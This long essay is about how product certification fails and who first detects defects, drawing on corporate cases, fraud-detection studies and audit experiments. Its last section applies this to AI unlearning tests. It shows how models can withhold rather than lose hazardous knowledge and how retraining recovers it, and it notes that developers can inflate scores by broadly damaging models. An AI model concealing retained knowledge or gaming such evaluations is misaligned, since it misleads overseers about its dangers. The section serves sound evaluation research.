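Ranbaxy Laboratories was an Indian manufacturer of generic medicines, cheaper copies of drugs whose patents have expired. To sell a generic in the United States, a company sends the FDA data showing that its copy acts like the original and stays stable in storage. Agency reviewers read the data but do not normally repeat the experiments.

In 2004 the World Health Organization found problems at an outside laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS medicines. Ranbaxy's new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, then asked Dinesh Thakur to find out how reliable the company's other data were. Thakur was director of research information and project management, so he could compare the applications sent to regulators in many countries with the records behind them. His team found results that did not come from any experiment. Late that year Kumar told a committee of the board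 that the company had used fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries.

Kumar soon left the company, and Thakur resigned in 2005. That August, Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name. He later said he had no choice but to alert the authorities because the company had known of the problems and failed to correct them, according to Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013). His lawyer called him the original source of the information that led to the government's earlier actions against Ranbaxy.

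Those actions came slowly. FDA inspectors visited one of the company's Indian plants in 2006. In 2008 the agency barred about 30 Ranbaxy drugs from the American market because of manufacturing deficiencies, and in 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data and test results, Business Standard reported. Thakur had filed a lawsuit on the government's behalf in 2007, under the same kind of law that Valisure later used in the ranitidine case. The court kept his suit sealed until the criminal case ended.

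On 13 May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony counts, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and making false statements to the government, according to Eban's *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (2013). The plea came nearly eight years after Thakur's first message to the FDA. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

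One of Ranbaxy's admissions shows why an outside laboratory would have struggled to find the fraud. A stability test measures a drug every several months to see whether it deteriorates. Ranbaxy sometimes ran a whole series of these tests within a few days, or even on one day, and reported them as though it had kept to the schedule. A chemist who bought the tablets could have measured their contents, but a tablet can meet its specification even if nobody ran the stability tests that the company reported. The missing tests could be discovered only from the company's own laboratory records.

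The guilty plea covered only particular drugs from two Indian plants, because prosecutors must prove specific offences. It neither confirmed nor refuted the count of 200 products in Kumar's warning to the board.

Thakur received $48.6 million. His lawyers at Stein Mitchell Muse & Cipollone said that he was entitled to 21 percent of the money that the federal government and participating states recovered in the civil settlement, and that he had reported the fraud without expecting any gain. They had an interest in presenting him that way, but he wrote to the FDA about two years before he sued, which is consistent with their claim about his motives.

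### Daihatsu's crash tests

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that specialises in small cars, had long been falsifying certification tests. In April 2023 it admitted rigging side-collision tests for 88,000 cars made in Thailand and Malaysia. Staff had cut notches in the door lining of the test cars so that it would break without leaving a sharp edge, but the cars on sale had no notches. Daihatsu discovered the rigging after a whistleblower's report, according to ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*. In May it also disclosed that it had submitted test results from one side of two hybrid models as if they came from the other, although both sides had to be tested.

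Daihatsu then commissioned an independent committee, chaired by the lawyer Makoto Kaiami, to look for more. Technical investigators from TÜV Rheinland Japan, part of the same group as PIP's certifier, also took part. On 20 December 2023, the committee reported another 174 irregularities in 25 categories of test. In total, the scandal involved 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). The models included cars that Daihatsu supplied to Toyota, Mazda and Subaru. Fortune (2023) reported that the irregularities dated back to 1989 and became more common from 2014.

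Most of the 174 cases were false statements in test reports, such as an incorrect speed. In 28, staff had tampered with the vehicle or the test. In some crash tests, they set off the airbag with a timer, whereas in a customer's car a sensor has to detect the collision. Such a test shows how well the airbag protects a passenger once it inflates, but not whether it will inflate in time.

The committee also had to explain why so many people had said nothing for so long. Daihatsu's development schedules were very tight, and a failed crash test could delay a launch. CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* quotes Kaiami as saying that the people running the manufacturing sites were under so much pressure for good results that they "couldn't report issues further up the chain of command". He called the workplace a "black box" and criticised senior managers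 for having so little contact with staff. In his account, employees kept quiet mainly because they expected that reporting a problem would bring them trouble and no help.

Daihatsu stopped shipping all its current models after the report. Toyota said it knew of no accidents connected with the irregularities. Japan's transport ministry ran its own tests and allowed most models back on sale in early 2024. Daihatsu had obtained its certificates dishonestly, but most of the cars were probably safe. Lumber Liquidators' false labels similarly turned out to be an unreliable sign of danger in customers' homes.

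### From an accusation to proof

Many employees at all three companies knew something was wrong. Shultz called the state of Theranos's technology an "open secret" inside the company. Some people at Ranbaxy had invented the false data that Thakur's team found, and Daihatsu's irregularities continued for more than three decades as new staff joined. Yet each exposure depended on one employee or a handful. A defect that hundreds of people know about may stay hidden if each has a reason to leave the reporting to someone else.

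The Theranos employees first tried to report the problems internally. When Cheung spoke to Balwani, he questioned her qualifications and asked whether she wanted to work there. She and Shultz also spoke to Shultz's grandfather, who dismissed their concerns. The company began making legal threats once it realised that a reporter was investigating. By May 2015 Holmes and Balwani had worked out who the reporter's three main sources were. Theranos accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreement. Shultz said the company also had private investigators follow him. He and his family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, according to KQED. At Cheung's new workplace, a man waited all day in a car to hand her a letter from the company's lawyer, David Boies.

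Thakur and Shultz both used false names when they first contacted regulators. A false name offers some protection, but it makes it harder for officials to judge whether the writer had access to the facts or has a grudge. A Theranos spokeswoman said in 2015 that many complaints to regulators turn out to be unsubstantiated. The company had an interest in saying so, but regulators do have to allow for that possibility.

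In each case, an outside body with access to the company's records settled the matter. CMS could enter the laboratory and examine two years of quality-control results. The FDA could inspect Ranbaxy's plants and, with the Justice Department, compel the company to produce documents. Daihatsu's committee had no such powers, but the company had commissioned it and cooperated. That cooperation probably explains much of why the committee finished sooner. It reported eight months after Daihatsu's first admission, whereas CMS issued its findings 21 months after the complaint to New York. The Ranbaxy investigation lasted eight years, according to People Matters' *Ranbaxy settles US suits, to pay fines of $500 million*.

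The outside body also has to find out how far a problem extends, since most employees see only part of a company. The employee's report that started the Daihatsu affair concerned a modified door lining, and the committee had to search for other problems. Thakur knew far more than most whistleblowers because Ranbaxy had assigned him to examine its whole range of products.

Delay gives a company time to lose or destroy records. A grand jury demanded a working copy of the database that, according to Holmes, held all of Theranos's patient results and quality-control data. The company supplied a copy that investigators could not open, and dismantled the original four days later. Prosecutors still had emails, CMS's report and the testimony of former employees, but nobody could recalculate the Edison's error rate from the full data.

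### Defects that nobody inside has noticed

Employees can report only what someone in the company knows. They are therefore a good source on falsified records, since somebody had to do the falsifying, and on product changes that a manufacturer conceals from its certifier. They are little help in finding a defect that nobody in the company knows about. As far as anyone has established, nobody at Infineon knew that the timing of its chips revealed secret keys, so no reward or legal protection could have produced a whistleblower, and Roche had to find the flaw by measuring a chip.

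Some defects fall between the two, because employees have seen signs of a problem without understanding its cause. Cheung could not explain why the Edison failed, but she knew that it kept giving wrong results for samples with known values. She also noticed that it reported a vitamin D deficiency every time she tested her own blood, while conventional machines did not. An outside expert could have started from those observations alone.

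She could make them because the laboratory ran the checks, even though it then ignored many of the results. If a company never runs a test that could reveal a defect, its employees have much less to report. They can still report that the test was never run, and a regulator would then know which test to demand but not what the result would be.

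## What studies of many cases show about detection

Surgeons, university researchers, investors and employees were among the first to detect the defects described so far. The table compares ten cases. It counts the years undetected from the start of the defect to its first detection, and adds the time to official confirmation where that came much later.

| Product | Certificate or approval | How the defect stayed hidden | First detector | Access needed | Years undetected | Was the first claim disputed? |
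|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP breast implants | European certificates for design and quality system | Gel changed after approval; false records | Surgeon in Marseille | Implants removed from patients | Almost 6 (over 7 to the inspection) | Yes, by PIP |
| Boeing 737 MAX | FAA certificate | Unrealistic test of pilots' reactions; regulator misinformed | Crash investigators | Flight data recorder | Under 2 | The fault, no; the danger of flying on, yes |
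| Volkswagen diesels | US emissions certificate | Software recognised the test | West Virginia University, for the ICCT | Cars and portable instruments | About 5 (7 to the admission) | Yes, by Volkswagen |
| Infineon chips (EUCLEAK) | Common Criteria | Evaluators did not test for it | Thomas Roche | A smart card and a YubiKey | More than 14 | No |
| Ranitidine | FDA approval | Required tests did not look for NDMA | Valisure | Tablets | Decades | Yes, by the FDA, and partly rightly |
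| Lumber Liquidators flooring | California formaldehyde certification | False labels | Xuhua Zhou, or possibly CARB | Flooring from a shop | Unknown | Yes, by the company |
| St. Jude heart devices | FDA approval | Approval did not reveal it | MedSec | Devices and home transmitters | Unknown | Yes, by the company |
| Theranos blood tests | Federal laboratory certificate | Failed readings dropped; outside samples run on other machines | Tyler Shultz, or arguably Adam Rosendorff | Quality-control records | About half a year (over 2 to the inspection findings) | Yes, by Theranos |
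| Ranbaxy medicines | FDA approval | Invented data | Dinesh Thakur | Internal laboratory records | Unknown | Thakur said the company knew and did not correct it |
| Daihatsu cars | Government safety certification | Altered test cars; false reports | An employee | Knowledge of the test cars | Up to 34 | No |

Outsiders found five of the ten defects by examining products they could buy or borrow. Three were in records and practices that only insiders could see, and the other two were discovered because the product had already hurt people. The certifier was never the first to find the defect.

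The ten cases in the table are known because the certificate failed, so they leave out the faults that certifiers caught. When a certifier finds a fault before approval, the manufacturer corrects it or drops the product, and there is no scandal to report. The table also leaves out every defect that nobody has found, and those may be of a different kind from the famous ones.

The cases also don't show that a first claim is usually right. In most of them, somebody disputed the first claim and a regulator later confirmed at least its central point. But a table of defects leaves out disputed claims that turned out to be wrong, such as the claim that Audi cars accelerated by themselves.

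A fair comparison of detection channels needs a list of cases compiled without regard to who discovered them. Shareholder lawsuits over corporate fraud in the United States come close to providing one, because law firms file them almost automatically when bad news lowers a large company's share price.

### Who finds corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 such lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept only suits involving American companies with assets of at least $750 million, and dropped those that judges had dismissed. They also dropped suits that settled for less than $3 million, since earlier research suggested that small settlements often mean a frivolous claim. Further exclusions left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before any verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

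The three economists then decided who had found each fraud by looking for whoever had started the chain of events that exposed it. Their searches returned about 800 news articles per case. A law student and at least one of the economists classified each case separately, and all three economists discussed the doubtful ones. A year later they classified every case again without consulting the first results.

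The rule sometimes credited a less familiar source. At Enron, the press named the employee Sherron Watkins as the whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. They credited the media only when an article did not attribute its information to anyone else, though they could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the reporter. Employees may therefore have exposed a larger share of cases than the study found.

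Short sellers were hard to identify because they have good reasons to stay anonymous. The economists credited a short seller if bets against the company's shares in the three months before the news were more than three standard deviations higher than in the year before. This rule is generous, because heavy betting may mean only that traders had heard what somebody else was about to reveal.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company itself disclosed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 frauds, employees found 17 percent, short sellers 14.5 percent and financial analysts about 14 percent. The media and industry-specific regulators found 13 percent each, and auditors 10 percent. The SEC, whose job includes policing this kind of fraud, found 7 percent.

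When Dyck and colleagues weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed, so that large frauds counted for more, the media's share of detections rose to 24 percent and the auditors' fell to 7 percent. A scoop about a famous company does more for a journalist's career than one about an obscure company. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times uncovered 10 of the 11 frauds found by daily newspapers. If the same holds for products, reporters will be of little help in finding a modest defect in a little-known component.

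Auditors are the most like product certifiers of these detectors, because they check a company's records and the company pays them. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client in the same year, compared with about 15 percent of those whose client's fraud came to light in some other way. The auditors who exposed fraud did not win significantly more new clients to make up for the loss.

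Auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6 percent before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law of 2002 that followed the Enron scandal, to 24 percent afterwards. The law gave independent directors the power to hire and dismiss auditors, and the fate of Enron's auditor had shown the profession how serious the consequences of missing a fraud could be. So much changed at once that nobody can say which reform mattered most.

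### Rewards and retaliation

Some employees can earn a great deal by reporting a fraud. Under the False Claims Act, the federal law behind lawsuits like Thakur's, a person who reveals a fraud against the government may receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The American government pays for much of the country's healthcare, so healthcare employees are more often eligible for this reward than other employees. Employees found 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in all other industries.

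Dyck and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Employees in regulated industries generally were no more likely to be the first to detect fraud, which counts against the idea that heavy regulation might make healthcare employees more alert to misconduct. Companies with fewer layers of management did have more employee whistleblowers, but the healthcare effect remained after accounting for this. Rewards did not seem to attract more baseless accusations, since the share of frivolous suits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere. The finding's weakness is its small sample. The percentages imply that only about 20 of the frauds were in healthcare, so one case more or less would move the 41 percent by several points.

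Most whistleblowers in the study had no such reward, and many suffered for speaking up. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. This figure may understate the risk, because employees who expected the harshest retaliation presumably kept quiet and so are not in the data.

Legal protection did not obviously help. The 2002 law strengthened safeguards against dismissal, but employees' share of detections fell from 18 percent before it to 13 percent after. With so few cases, the drop may be due to chance. Still, protection against dismissal does little to help an employee whose colleagues shun them, who is never promoted, or whose company goes bankrupt when the fraud comes out.

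### Why fraud examiners report more tips

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, and 55 percent of the tips came from employees. Internal audits found 15 percent and management reviews 13 percent, while external auditors found only about 2 percent.

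The ACFE's figure of 43 percent for tips can't be compared directly with the results of the study of shareholder lawsuits, because the ACFE classified frauds by how they were found, while Dyck and colleagues classified them by who found them. Employees supplied 55 percent of the ACFE's tips, customers 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent. Employees' tips therefore uncovered about 24 percent of the ACFE's frauds (55 percent of 43 percent), which is not far from the 17 percent that employees uncovered in the lawsuit study.

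Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the kind of fraud. The ACFE accepts only cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Nine in ten involved stealing or misusing its assets, and the median loss was $104,000. The employer is the victim and wants to know, so an employee can tell a manager. Among whistleblowers who did not use a formal reporting channel, the largest group, 32 percent, went to their direct supervisor. In the shareholder lawsuits, investors accused the company itself of misleading them, and an employee's supervisor might have been part of the scheme.

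The two sets of cases also come from different sources. Fraud examiners chose which investigations to describe, so a fraud that no examiner investigated could not appear. Of the examiners who answered, 59 percent worked in-house for a single employer. Dyck and colleagues started from court records, but they covered only large listed companies and excluded discoveries that companies made internally.

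In most of the employee cases in the table, as in the shareholder lawsuits, the company gained from the concealment. Employees at Theranos and Ranbaxy had little reason to expect their managers to welcome a report. The ACFE figures are a better guide to cases where one technician fakes a test result to hide a mistake from an employer who would want to correct it.

### How much fraud nobody finds

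Both studies describe only the frauds that somebody found. To estimate the rest, a researcher needs the detection likelihood, the share of existing frauds that ever come to light. It connects the known cases to the true total through a basic rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

The left side is the share of all companies that commit fraud. The numerator is the share that commit fraud and are caught, which anyone can calculate from public records. The denominator is the likelihood that a fraud is detected, which nobody can observe directly because that would require a list of the undetected frauds.

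Dyck, Morse and Zingales later measured indirectly how much corporate fraud goes undetected, using the sudden end of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited Enron and about a fifth of America's large listed companies. When Enron's fraud came out in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients fell under suspicion and soon had to find new auditors. The new auditors did not want to inherit a hidden fraud, and journalists and short sellers were looking for the next Enron. The collapse therefore worked like an experiment in which one group of companies was suddenly inspected much more thoroughly than the rest.

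The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because the frauds had already started, the new scrutiny could expose them but could not have deterred them. For each group, the rate of exposed fraud equals the rate of fraud multiplied by the chance of being caught:

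Exposed rate, other companies = Pr(fraud, others) × Pr(caught given fraud, others)

Exposed rate, Andersen clients = Pr(fraud, Andersen) × Pr(caught given fraud, Andersen)

Two assumptions turn these equations into an estimate. The first is that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, so the two fraud rates cancel when one line is divided by the other. The second is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, which makes their chance of being caught equal to 1. What remains is the detection likelihood under ordinary scrutiny:

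Pr(caught given fraud, others) = exposed rate, other companies / exposed rate, Andersen clients

If investigators exposed fraud at 2 percent of the other companies and 6 percent of Andersen's clients (invented figures), the detection likelihood would be 2/6, or one third.

The real data gave nearly the same answer. The ratio was 0.29 for securities frauds that auditors exposed and 0.34 for corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors. Combining the two gave 0.33 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two frauds in three stayed hidden.

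If the public record shows fraud at 3.3 percent of large companies in a given year, dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, gives a total rate of 10 percent. Out of 1,000 companies, 33 would commit frauds that eventually come to light, and another 67 would commit frauds that never do. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 0.33 gives a total between about 73 and 138 companies. The 10 percent figure is close to the economists' own main estimate, which started from an observed rate of 3.4 percent.

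When the economists used all securities fraud lawsuits instead, the ratio was 0.47, which would turn the same 3.3 percent into 7 percent. They preferred 0.33 because the second assumption fits the broader group of lawsuits less well. That group includes matters such as undisclosed price-fixing, which a new auditor would probably not notice.

That assumption is surely too strong even for accounting fraud, and it makes the estimated detection likelihood too high. If the new scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of the frauds at Andersen's clients, the true likelihood would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and more fraud would be hidden than the estimate implies.

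A failure of the first assumption would have the opposite effect. If Andersen had been a lax auditor with unusually dishonest clients, more of their frauds would have come to light because there were more to find. The economists checked eight indicators of misconduct from 1998 to 2000 and found no excess among Andersen's clients. The two groups also looked alike in 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. It is harder to rule out that nervous new auditors insisted on correcting accounts that were merely debatable. Each such correction would make ordinary scrutiny look worse than it was.

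### Estimating what two channels both missed

A collapse like Andersen's is rare. Another method needs only two searches of the same population, and biologists have long used it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For defects, let n₁ be the number that one channel finds, n₂ the number that another finds, and m the number that both find. The estimated total is

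N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, laboratories found 40 defective products, employees reported 30, and 12 products appeared on both lists. The employees reported 12 of the laboratories' 40, or 30 percent. If they also reported 30 percent of all defective products, their 30 reports imply a total of 100. Together, the laboratories and employees found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 of these and missed 42.

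The calculation works only under the strict conditions listed in *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023). The population must not change between the searches, so manufacturers cannot fix defects or create new ones in the meantime. Researchers must be able to match items that appear on both lists, which is hard when one faulty software library sits inside many differently named products, as with Estonia's identity cards. Within each search, every item must have the same chance of discovery.

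The two channels must also be independent, meaning that a discovery by one does not change the chance of a discovery by the other. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The people compiling the lists may communicate, or the items may differ in a way that affects both searches, even if the searchers never speak to each other.

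In the invented example, communication between employees and laboratories would badly distort the estimate. If employees heard about the laboratories' findings and repeated some of them, so that the overlap rose from 12 to 24, the formula would give 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 defects. The two lists together would contain 46, so only four defects would seem to be missing, when 54 actually are. If employees instead avoided defects that a laboratory had already reported, and the overlap fell to four, the estimate would rise to 300.

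Differences between the defects can be a worse problem, because they don't show up in the lists. If the 100 defects in the first example were only the conspicuous ones, and there were 100 more that neither laboratories nor employees could detect, the lists would be the same and the formula would still give 100. Its estimate of missed defects leaves out any that neither channel could have found.

Researchers often use capture-recapture on health and population records, where the same people tend to appear on both lists. This makes the estimated total too low, according to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017). Software engineers have found the same bias when several inspectors look for defects in one document. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors,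 no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

Famous product defects would almost always violate the independence condition. Zhou, Tilson, Global Community Monitor and "60 Minutes" all found formaldehyde in the same retailer's flooring, but two of the four were following up the others' findings. Their agreement strengthens the case against the flooring but is almost no help in estimating how many other faulty products they missed. That estimate would require two teams to search the same set of products without seeing each other's results.

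### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make official checks more reliable comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

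The old system's rules for auditors looked strict, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

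The experiment included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
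- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot in the air, and that 73 percent were only just within it. In the repeat measurements, 59 percent of the plants exceeded the limit. Readings just under a limit attract little attention, which gives auditors who invent readings a reason to choose them.

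Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed 29 percent of readings. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reports remained, and readings just below the limit for dust and soot were still suspiciously common.

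Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found a 28 percent reduction, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network that supported the work. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had reason to worry, since the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about one plant in ten during the year before the study. More truthful reports might have achieved less if nobody had been willing to act on them.

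The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee alone would leave the auditor dependent on the plant, and with repeat measurements alone, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. In 2015 Gujarat adopted statewide rules under which software assigns auditors at random.

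### How far the evidence carries over to products

The evidence on fraud applies best to defects that a company conceals. The 17 percent share for employees does not apply to flaws like Infineon's, which apparently nobody in the company had noticed. Independent testers probably matter more for products than for accounts, because anyone can buy a box of flooring and send it to a laboratory, while outsiders cannot test a company's ledgers that way.

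The finding about rewards should carry over more easily. Employees of drug makers and hospital chains face similar risks when they speak up, and both may qualify for a share of the money if the government was a customer. Thakur was rewarded for exposing false data about products. But the law under which he was paid does not cover defects in products that only private customers buy, such as laminate flooring.

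The detection likelihood of 0.33 describes accounting fraud at large American companies around 2001 and should not be applied to anything else. Janovsky and colleagues linked about 7 percent of certified security products to known flaws, but dividing that figure by 0.33 would produce a precise-looking number with no basis. A comparable estimate for products would require a comparable event, such as a large certifier closing suddenly and its competitors re-examining everything it had approved.

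The Gujarat audits are closer to product certification, since private auditors compared physical measurements with legal limits and were paid by the companies they audited. The same remedy could plausibly help wherever a certifier skips a test or distorts a result, as with formaldehyde in flooring. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. European medical device certifiers, for example, may have been doing much more of the required work than Gujarat's auditors, which would leave less room for improvement.

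Even with better incentives, the repeat measurements could expose a false reading but not a weakness in the test itself, like the one Volkswagen exploited, because the engineering colleges used the same methods as the auditors.

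## Independent tests for hazardous knowledge left in AI models

Repeating a developer's unlearning test has the same limitation as repeating the Gujarat auditors' measurements. The usual test is a set of multiple-choice questions, and an outsider who repeats it can get the same low score as the developer and still not know whether the model has lost the knowledge.

### What a low score can mean

WMDP is a benchmark on biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The benchmark comes with collections of biology and computer-security documents that researchers can train models to unlearn. A drop in a model's score towards 25 percent would be good evidence that unlearning had removed the knowledge if the model had learned the answers from those documents.

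For the computer-security questions, that is doubtful. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched the documents for the longer words in each correct answer. Only 46.1 percent of the 1,987 answers shared at least one such word with the documents. The researchers read five of the matches and judged four to be coincidences. A question about how Windows stores passwords matched a document about graphics memory on phones because the answer contained "special" and the document contained "specially". They estimated that the documents teach the answers to 10 to 15 percent of the questions.

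Five matches are very few to base an estimate on, and a word search misses documents that give an answer in different words. Hu and colleagues also had a reason to look for a mismatch, since their own unlearning method lowered the score by only three to five points. But more than half of the answers had no visible link to the documents, and that figure does not depend on the five matches. For the biology questions, 92.9 percent of answers shared a word with the documents. Nobody has reported checking how many of those matches are coincidences, so the finding should not be extended to biology.

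The mismatch makes both small and large drops in the score hard to interpret. Suppose the documents taught the model the answers to 12 percent of the questions, and it answered all of those correctly. After a perfect removal it would have to guess, and would still get a quarter of them right, so its score would fall by only nine points. A much larger fall suggests that the developer has damaged the model's knowledge of computing in general. Hu and colleagues give this explanation for the large drops produced by RMU, a widely used method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics. A developer could therefore report a better result by damaging the model broadly than by removing exactly the right documents.

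Other benchmarks also fail to distinguish a model that withholds information from one that lacks it. *TOFU*, which tests whether a model has forgotten 200 invented authors, gives a good score to a model that refuses to answer, even if other methods would extract the information. *K-Bench* (2026) criticises this and the other leading benchmarks for examining only one kind of model output. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) adds that these benchmarks never try to extract the information. Its extension of WMDP does, and it also asks harmless questions close to the forbidden topic to check whether unlearning has damaged the model's answers to those as well.

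### Stored or relearned

Questioning a model cannot settle whether hazardous knowledge remains, so researchers also retrain it and see what returns. The meaning of the result depends on what they teach it. Imagine a man who learned French as a child and now seems unable to speak it. If he starts naming furniture after a few lessons about food, he must have had the furniture words in his memory all along. If a teacher takes him through the whole dictionary, he will know those words afterwards whether or not he knew them before, and the lessons show only how long it takes to learn French.

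An examiner can retrain a model on some of the removed facts and then test it on other removed facts unrelated to those. If the model answers correctly, it still had those facts stored, and the developer's claim of removal is false. Retraining on all the removed material shows only how much training it takes to restore it. That is still useful to measure, because someone who has the documents and wants to misuse the model does not care whether retraining recovers stored knowledge or teaches it again.

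Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave removal an exact definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949 (it was 1948). Imagine repeating the model's training and unlearning in a world where the right answer was 1949. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols,

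I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights after training, and U(θ) is its weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can rerun history for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated the definition with an experiment. They listed facts that gave no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on most of the list and tested it on the rest. The retraining contained no hint of the test answers, so if the model did better than guessing, the answers must have come from its weights. They summarised the result as

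Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. In an invented example, the original model gets 60 percent of these facts right. After unlearning, it gets 30 percent, close to guessing, and the developer says the unlearning worked. An examiner then retrains the model on the other facts, and its accuracy on the left-out facts rises to 54 percent. The recovery rate is 54/60, or 90 percent.

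The formula does not correct for lucky guesses. With four options, a model that had never known the facts would get about 25 percent right, and the formula would give it a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42 percent. Subtracting 25 from both accuracies gives a fairer figure of 29/35, or 83 percent. Running the same retraining on a model that never learned the facts gives a better baseline. Deeb and Roger did this with a set of invented birthdays, and the model scored at most 31.2 percent.

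### What the 2024 experiment found

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. The facts they tried to erase included the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. In each test, they retrained the model on 628 of these facts and held back another 157 to check for recovery. Among versions of the model that had lost no more than 5 percent of their accuracy on other subjects, the recovery rate for knowledge from the original training was above 88 percent with every method. In one experiment, they strengthened the unlearning until the model had lost most of its other knowledge, and retraining still brought back much of what they had tried to erase.

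The researchers had taught the model the invented birthdays, however, in a short extra round of training. For these, the recovery rate was below 35 percent with two of the three methods, roughly what guessing would produce, so a developer can get a good result on this test. But facts that a model learns late and briefly may be easier to remove. Benchmarks built on invented facts, such as *TOFU*, therefore probably make unlearning look more effective than it would be for knowledge absorbed in a model's main training.

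Although a high recovery rate proves that the model stored the knowledge, a low rate does not prove that the knowledge was removed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a mild version of this by building a model that hid some people's birthdays but still gave other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 percent, but Deeb and Roger were unsure whether this result would hold in more natural cases.

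The test also needs a list of facts where knowing one doesn't help a model guess another. Nobody can divide a skill such as programming into pieces like that, and much of the concern about biological weapons involves skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. For skills, an examiner may have to settle for measuring how much training the model needs to relearn them.

### Relearning with a comparison

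The amount of retraining a model needs is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that learns quickly may have retained nothing. Hu and colleagues therefore included a model that had never seen the material. They briefly retrained several models on 40 of 400 question-and-answer pairs about *TOFU*'s invented authors, then measured the probability each model gave to the correct answers. The probability rose by 0.05 in the model that had never seen the material, which is how much the 40 pairs could teach by themselves. It rose by 0.15 after their own unlearning method and by 0.67 after RMU. Both methods had brought the probability close to zero before the retraining, so they would have scored about the same on an ordinary test.

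Traces of earlier training can survive even if nobody tries to hide them. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), researchers trained speech models on German, switched them to another language, and later taught them German again. These models reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than models that had never heard German. They lost this advantage when the researchers cut out their earliest layers, which apparently held the traces. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes a similar advantage for individual facts. A saving of this size is good evidence that something remained in the model, but it would be little practical help to someone trying to build a weapon.

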